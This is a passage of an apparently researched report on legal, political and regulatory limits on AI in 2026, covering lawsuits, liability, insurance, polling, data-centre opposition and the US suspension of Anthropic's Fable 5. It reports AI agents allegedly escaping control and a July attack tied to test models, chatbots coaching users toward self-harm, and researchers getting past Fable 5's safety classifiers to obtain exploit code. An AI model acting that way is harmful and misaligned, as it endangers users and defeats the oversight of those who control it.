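They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of the public at large.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the order the nonprofits want, which would bar five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of the filing, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. A complete victory would therefore leave today's chatbots in use, much as increasingly strict American nuclear regulation left the old plants running. The order also wouldn't bind Chinese developers or other American ones.

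The plaintiffs first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have needed to show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with AI's dangers. That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

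Getting the order is likely to be much harder. The worst harm in the complaint hasn't happened, and lawyers were already doubtful in September about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. A judge could respond to the July hacking, which did happen, by ordering better containment of test models without freezing anything. A freeze would also need a definition of "more capable". If a new model were better at mathematics, worse at writing and half the price, the judge would have to decide whether the company could release it. Many judges would rather leave that decision to legislators.

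On 13 November, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The plaintiffs may have a long wait. In 2000, Californian local governments began a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint, which the United States had banned for household use in 1978. The governments won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014, which an appeals court later reduced, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

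### States in court

State governments have better prospects than the nonprofits, partly because a state attorney general can enforce consumer law even if the state has lost no money. Several states are using the courts to press for changes that the federal government has declined to impose (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

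Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would, among other things, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. The judge hadn't ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

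California followed in mid-November with a suit that its attorney general announced in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This is a more ordinary argument than the nonprofits make, since a judge could accept it without deciding whether AI will destroy humanity.

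| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main orders sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June; injunction requested in September | No new OpenAI models without outside safeguards; no ChatGPT for minors |
| Eight other states | October | Financial penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | No systems more capable than those at filing; no AI autonomously running AI research |
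| California | Mid-November | Penalties of $2,500 per violation; controls on how OpenAI tests models |

Only Florida's request would take an existing chatbot away from a large group of people, and it would leave adults' access alone.

The penalties OpenAI faces in California could be very small or very large, depending on what counts as one violation. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 losses of control. If each is one violation, OpenAI would owe about $200,000. But California has also accused OpenAI of misleading the public, and courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. The state won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh when a court counted violations this way.

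OpenAI's 2026 pause in training its most capable models is poor evidence that injunctions work, because Walker and Lotz show that the company announced the pause before Florida asked for one. Florida's June lawsuit, the July attack and its aftermath may all have added to the pressure.

Lawsuits can also push companies to go faster. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users argue that a joint slowdown illegally restrains competition. If they win, companies that want to slow down will have to do it separately, and each will worry that the others will overtake it.

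### When a chatbot harms its user

The best-known early case is about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including product liability, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, on terms they didn't disclose.

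In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though adults kept their access. The change took a popular product away from some of its most enthusiastic users. The lawsuits were only part of the reason, since regulators and senators were also asking questions.

OpenAI has made smaller changes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company, and it introduced parental controls the next month. In another case, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If higher courts accept that defence, many claims over what chatbots tell people would fail, even when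 serious harm followed. If they reject it, developers would have a strong reason to make chatbots refuse more requests, but little reason to shut them down.

### Copyright and the price of carrying on

The largest sum so far has come from a copyright case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its Claude models on pirated books, and a federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, with about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement is worth roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Anthropic kept selling Claude. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which permits some copying without permission, so Anthropic's main legal problem was where it got the books.

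EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to raise $64.35 billion by selling shares in November 2026. Its $1.5 billion payment, which would bankrupt most companies, was about 2 per cent of that amount.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*, and the owners of 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded want nearly $50 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. These figures are close to the maximum under American law, which is $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. At that rate, 20,000 songs would come to $3 billion, compared with $60 million at the $3,000 a work that authors received.

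Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November 2026 a judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its CEO over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers amend their complaint. A judge had called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" in a hearing on 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Procedural rulings can also help defendants. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* describes a June ruling that a group of writers must sue six companies separately, which will cost the writers far more than one joint case.

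One copyright suit did help to close an AI company. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for copying its material to build an AI tool for legal research. Ross shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and a judge didn't reject its fair use defence until 2025. Legal costs are much more likely to close a start-up than a company worth hundreds of billions, so copyright may affect who sells AI more than whether people can use it.

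### Who pays when a person trusted the machine

So far, courts have mostly held the professional responsible. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Similar cases have become common and the penalties have grown. In 2025, a court-appointed official ordered two American law firms to pay about $31,000 for a brief with false citations, and a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000. Lawyers have kept using AI, and they can avoid these fines by checking the citations. The sanctions support a mild form of the middle version, because they hold a human responsible for every filing but still allow AI to draft it.

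Businesses can't easily blame their software for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Keeping a human in charge doesn't always protect the developer from liability. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked down for his phone. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. That is more than the total cost of 800 of the $300,000 errors in the example above. Firms that fear liability may be thinking more of such verdicts than of the average claim.

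Medicine has few comparable rulings, so doctors have to guess at their liability. To test how jurors might react, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had followed or rejected an AI's advice, in an experiment published in 2021. Participants saw doctors who followed advice to give the standard treatment as more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not make doctors seem similarly more reasonable. This suggests that American doctors have less to fear from using AI than some of them believe, though reading a short description of a case is very different from sitting through a trial with an injured patient present.

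Chappidi and Singh list liability among the reasons organisations give up AI projects, but a decision by a company's lawyers to veto a product seldom becomes public. Most large companies that have been publicly sued have paid or changed their products and carried on. Their experience is weak evidence of how liability affects hospitals and small firms that never launched a product.

### What insurers exclude

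Many firms would buy insurance rather than carry the risk themselves. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording is widely used by American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest stops a business's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage, or harms such as libel that arise from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only libel and similar harms.

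The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged "use, deployment, or development" of AI. Read literally, the clause could leave an accountant without cover for a mistake because a chatbot had helped with the spreadsheet.

A business whose insurance excludes AI claims can still use AI. A national hospital chain can set money aside for claims, but a small clinic with the same exclusion might reasonably decide to wait. Exclusions can also be a step towards specialised insurance. Verisk's insurance arm introduced exclusions for data breaches in 2014, and companies now spend around $15 billion a year on separate cyber policies. Specialist AI policies already exist. In 2025, for example, the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses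 businesses suffer when AI tools perform badly.

In its November 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs point out. The warning is plausible because one widely copied model could cause losses in many countries at once, although companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later.

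### Laws that widen or narrow liability

The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI won't have to prove that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complicated for them to prove one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. But the European Commission has withdrawn a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence laws. Many technology companies welcomed the withdrawal, though it left them with different rules in each country.

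Since January 2026, California law has stopped companies from escaping a claim by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. It has also let people injured by a companion chatbot sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the chatbot's operator broke the state's safety rules. Safety statutes for frontier developers, by contrast, rely mainly on reporting duties and fines.

Two 2025 bills in Congress would have opposite effects on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The RISE Act would shield developers from suits over mistakes made by professionals using their AI, provided the developers published enough about how it works. This would give companies another reason to build AI that advises doctors rather than replacing them. Congress had stopped short of regulating AI by November 2026, as Swenson notes, though it may do more under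 its new Democratic majority.

### Whether clear liability would speed adoption

Liability may also help AI spread. Clear liability rules let insurers estimate a price, and a hospital that can buy cover for a known premium no longer has to fear an unlimited loss. Insurers will also want evidence before they set a price, which gives developers a reason to measure errors properly. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, argue that insurance can speed adoption this way. They have an interest in saying so, but there is a good precedent. Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its approval helped buyers tell safe products from dangerous ones.

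In the worked example, a reliable test showing that the improved tool errs once in 20,000 cases would lower the insurer's estimate from $28.50 to $15. The firm could then afford to deploy the tool, even though the tool itself hadn't changed. Greater certainty would not help if it confirmed that the tool costs more than it saves.

Lawsuits nearly drove a useful vaccine off the American market in the 1980s, before Congress intervened. Early in the decade, parents brought many suits over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Later research mostly failed to support the link, but by then several manufacturers had left the market and doctors faced shortages. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without a finding of fault. The law largely protected manufacturers from suits, and vaccination continued. Litigation restricted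 the supply for years rather than decades, because legislators could see that the country was about to lose the vaccine.

Nuclear power suggests that insurance may not be enough to bring AI into everyday use. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and promised public money for the part that insurers wouldn't cover. The law, which is still in force in amended form, removed an obstacle that might have stopped utilities from building reactors at all, but it didn't prevent the industry's troubles in the 1970s.

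## Public opinion and political opposition

Regulators and courts have mostly restricted AI one product at a time. Broader restrictions would probably need voters' support, and Klee expects a frightened public to demand them. Americans already say in polls that they dislike AI quite strongly, but it is much less clear what they would do about it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four per cent said it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27 per cent said it was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center found a similar share in February, when 63 per cent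 said "too quickly", though only 2 per cent said "too slowly" and 16 per cent were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. In all five, more people were negative than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers people could choose. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did, which left few on the positive side. The table shows three of the five surveys and the AP-NORC poll.

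| Poll, 2026 | Adults surveyed | Question about AI | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | How its increased use in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Its effect on people's daily lives | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Its effect on society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |
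| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | How fast it is developing | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

Roser points out that the ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's surveys rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. But most of that change came early. The share of people who were more concerned than excited was already 52 per cent in August 2023, and it was 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent a year later (Pew Research Center, 2026). General attitudes hardly moved over those three years even though AI improved enormously, so more capable AI won't necessarily make the public more hostile.

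The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. When asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably right, but it's a weak belief, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do. In the same poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves.

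Most Americans want AI slowed down and supervised. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These answers are about future models, so they don't show much desire to take away today's chatbots.

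About 40 per cent of American voters would ban AI in most industries, according to polls that The Economist cited in June and that Stenlund (2026) summarised in Swedish in *AI-kritiken växer i styrka*. This result comes closer to the clampdown that some forecasters expect, but it's hard to know how seriously people meant this without seeing the exact question.

### Where attitudes differ

People in much of the world are more positive about AI than Americans are. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about products that use AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Across all 32 countries, 51 per cent were excited and 50 per cent nervous, and many people were both. In Britain only 29 per cent were excited and 62 per cent nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Optimism may also be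 falling. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks fell.

Gallup similarly found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. But Pew Research Center found more concern than excitement across 25 countries in spring 2025, with the share who were mainly concerned ranging from 16 per cent in South Korea to about half in the United States. The surveys covered different countries, and Pew asked about AI's growing use in daily life, which may worry people more than AI in general.

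Trust in regulators varies even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data, cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in its chapter on public opinion. In the survey, 81 per cent of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. If Western voters restrict AI and Asian voters don't, the split could put the more cautious countries under pressure to change.

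Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. In a 2024 survey reported in the AI Index, Pew asked American adults and AI experts whether AI would have a positive effect in various fields over the next 20 years.

| Field | Public expecting a positive effect | AI experts expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
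| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |

The public is most hopeful about AI in medicine, where licensing and device rules restrict it heavily, and least hopeful about AI in personal relationships, where the law places few limits on chatbots. If public opinion were the main source of restrictions, one would expect nearly the opposite. Older laws on medicine seem to matter more than current public opinion of AI.

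Driving is a different case, because people fear the product itself. In early 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA found that 13 per cent of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, while about six in ten were afraid to. Waymo's ridership grew quickly anyway. Its customers may come from the minority who trust the technology, and a robotaxi company can fill its cars for years without persuading anyone else.

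### Using what they distrust

The usual objection to polls like these is that people tell pollsters they distrust AI but use it anyway. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four American adults uses a chatbot every day, and that more adults expect AI to have a bad effect on them than a good one.

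The Americans who use AI and those who distrust it are mostly the same people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76 per cent said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 27 per cent had never used an AI tool, so about 73 per cent had. Together the two groups add up to 149 per cent, so at least 49 per cent of Americans belong to both.

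But it is sensible to use a chatbot while trusting it only some of the time, because the user chooses the question, sees the answer and can ignore it. Someone whose bail or disability benefit depends on an AI's decision can't do any of that. A person could therefore ask ChatGPT for a recipe every evening and still vote against AI judges without being a hypocrite. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 51 per cent had used AI for research but only 20 per cent for medical advice, so people also seem to be more careful in their own lives when the stakes are higher.

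Joachim Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before ChatGPT's release and about 1,500 afterwards, asking how much of a role AI should have in various decisions. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Familiarity with chatbots evidently didn't make the Swiss public more willing to let AI make decisions. News coverage of AI also changed between the surveys, so chatbots may not have caused the rise in opposition.

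Some experimental evidence also suggests that people resist AI in medicine even when it performs as well as a doctor. In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with 27 per cent when a computer would, although the students were told both were equally accurate. The study predates ChatGPT, and choosing one's own care is not quite the same as consenting to a public policy.

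*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that daily users in the 37 countries Gallup surveyed were more likely to trust AI to give accurate information. Gallup's researchers don't know whether using AI builds trust or trust leads people to use AI more. A study could test this by giving randomly chosen people free access to a good AI model for a year and asking them, before and after, whether AI should decide parole cases. If heavy use made them more willing, opposition to AI in public decisions could fade as use spreads. If it didn't, the middle version of the forecast could still hold even in a country where everyone uses AI every day.

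### Customers and unions

Distrust can limit AI without any new law if customers refuse to buy products that use it. In April 2025, angry users threatened to delete the language-learning app Duolingo after its chief executive announced that the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. Duolingo still had 40 per cent more daily users in the following quarter than a year earlier, but this growth was at the bottom of the company's forecast range, which the chief executive blamed partly on the backlash. He softened his language, and Duolingo kept using AI.

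A boycott like this is hard to sustain because most customers can't see how much AI went into a product, and those who can may not care. A boycott works better when the AI itself is the product and customers have a good alternative.

Unions have more leverage, since a strike can stop production. American video game performers struck for nearly eleven months, mainly over AI, and ratified a contract in July 2025. Studios can still use AI, but they must now get a performer's consent to make a digital replica of their voice or movements, and pay for it. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike.

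Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stricter terms. Their six-year contract, ratified in February 2025 after a short strike, bans fully automated port equipment but allows machines that people operate or supervise. This is one of the clearest examples of the middle version, because the ban applies however safe or productive the equipment becomes. It covers automation generally rather than AI in particular, and it expires in 2030. The union could win it because a few thousand people can close a port. Copywriters and translators have no comparable power, and a company can replace them one freelance job at a time.

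Some workers want a share of the profits from AI rather than limits on it. Stenlund notes that Samsung employees in South Korea demanded higher pay after the company's profits from AI-related chips rose sharply. If higher pay wins over enough workers, economic gain will weaken resistance to AI, as the forecast's opponents expect.

### Data centres

Opponents have had their biggest successes against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Unlike a chatbot, a new data centre usually needs zoning approval and a connection to the grid, so a few hundred angry residents can block one by persuading a town council to vote against it.

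Most polls show majorities against having one nearby:

| Poll | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|
| Politico | 28% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 57% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 65% |
| Decision Desk/SurveyMonkey, 2026 | 69% |
| Heatmap Pro, August 2026 | 75% |

The Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the others. In it, 37 per cent supported a local data centre and about a third neither supported nor opposed one. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports the Reuters/Ipsos figure and adds that fourteen states were considering moratoriums on new projects.

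Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer than comparing different polls. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that Heatmap Pro, which tracks energy projects, found only 4 per cent of registered voters would strongly support a data centre in their area, down from 13 per cent a year earlier. Opposition to data centres has therefore grown quickly, while general attitudes to AI have stayed roughly flat. Much of this opposition is about electricity bills, water and noise, and many of the same people might object just as strongly to a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

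Stenlund cites The Economist's figure of nearly $100 billion in American projects stopped by protesters. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, had earlier counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone. If The Economist's figure comes from that count, it overstates what protesters have stopped, since a delayed project may still go ahead.

Heatmap Pro found that developers cancelled at least 25 American data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, a substantial amount compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all American data centres drew on average in 2023. However, developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, and some of these projects might have failed for other reasons.

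A cancelled project can also reappear somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a data centre campus expected to cost $3.6 billion. The developer then planned to build outside the city limits with a design that uses far less water, and in December state regulators approved its electricity contract. Protesters had forced a redesign and some delay.

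Many opponents would probably accept data centres on better terms. In the Politico poll, support for a local data centre fell from 37 to 23 per cent if it would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did, so a developer could prevent much of the loss by keeping bills from rising at all. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America needs data centres to compete with China. A call to build them while protecting consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for a call to slow or stop construction.

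Unlike a halt to building nuclear plants, even a complete halt to data centres in one state wouldn't keep AI out of use there, because residents could still reach models running elsewhere. Opponents of data centres could still affect users by making computing scarce enough to raise prices or delay new models. A national shortage would most harm uses that need a lot of computing, such as agents that work for days.

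### Elections and new laws

Georgia had an early test of whether such anger could win an election. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity, with more than 60 per cent of the vote. They had campaigned against rising bills, which many voters connected with data centres. In December, before the two Democrats took their seats, the all-Republican commission approved Georgia Power's plan to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity, largely for data centres.

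According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Democrats and Republicans across the country reversed their positions on data centres as the projects became unpopular. In Pennsylvania's race for governor, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centres. The state also adopted data-centre regulations with its 2026–27 budget, and their requirements begin in summer 2027. Shapiro later promoted what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation.

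Polling in Pennsylvania also gives some idea of how much voters care. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 56 per cent approved of Shapiro's performance overall, but only 24 per cent approved of his handling of data centres. At least 32 per cent of voters therefore approved of him without approving of how he handled the issue. They may have disliked the data centres or had no opinion, but either way the issue didn't turn them against him.

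National polls can easily make AI look more important to voters than it is. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. When a pollster asks about each item separately, people can call all of them important without having to choose between them. Pollsters would learn more by making people choose between AI and issues such as the price of groceries or health care.

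AI was a topic in the November 2026 elections, and Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in major races. The industry spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen's venture capital firm helps fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. Democrats won back control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they are stressing the need to regulate AI.

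But that doesn't mean AI won them the election. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A two-point lead is too small to be sure of in a poll that size. To measure AI's effect, one could compare how votes shifted in similar districts with and without a disputed data centre.

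Opinion is also becoming more partisan, which may make legislation harder. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives did. Trump opposes slowing AI down because of competition with China. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required in both chambers to override him.

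Public opposition has so far slowed construction in some places and changed what politicians say in many more, but it has ended few existing uses of AI. The union contracts are the strongest exceptions, but they cover small groups of workers. If Congress passes no safety standards by the 2028 election, even though voters overwhelmingly want them, that would be good evidence that dislike of AI is too shallow, or American government too easily blocked, to produce without a disaster the clampdown that Klee expects.

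## Restrictions on releasing the most capable models

Congress has passed no law restricting AI models, but on 12 June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers. The publicly available model returned 19 days later. The shutdown is the closest any event has come to the strong version of the forecast, in which advanced AI stays inside laboratories.

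### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic had already restricted a model voluntarily in April. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

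On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors built on the same model, releasing Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, because this makes it harder to get a dangerous one through.

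Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could no longer use either model without a licence. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards and got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

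Anthropic later gave the same task to weaker models, and every one it tried could write the same code, including its own Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not keep this ability from them. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government has said little about its reasons. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an official evaluation of the risks and hadn't needed a review by other departments. Officials may have worried less about this bypass than about a worse one that someone might find next.

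On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often, so the model is slightly more restricted than before.

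### An export law used as an off switch

Trade lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, it tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something, and it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the Commerce Department's action "novel and uncertain". The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that letting someone use an AI model counts as exporting it.

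American rules treat handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who asks Fable 5 a question receives only the answer, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers, a method known as distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Although people can do that, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America the running version as an export. The comparison is fairly persuasive, though distillation may be much easier than the reverse engineering that the rule's drafters had in mind.

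The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, but another such letter would raise the same questions.

Even if the courts accept the government's theory, export law is a poor way to keep AI from Americans. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could comply with the next letter by cutting off foreign users, such as a hospital in Toronto, and keep serving Americans. Foreign governments would then have good reason to back their own models or adopt Chinese ones, and this rivalry between countries would undermine the restriction.

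### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that it also sets up classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a government-managed review period.

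After the Fable 5 letter, the invitation seemed less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order.

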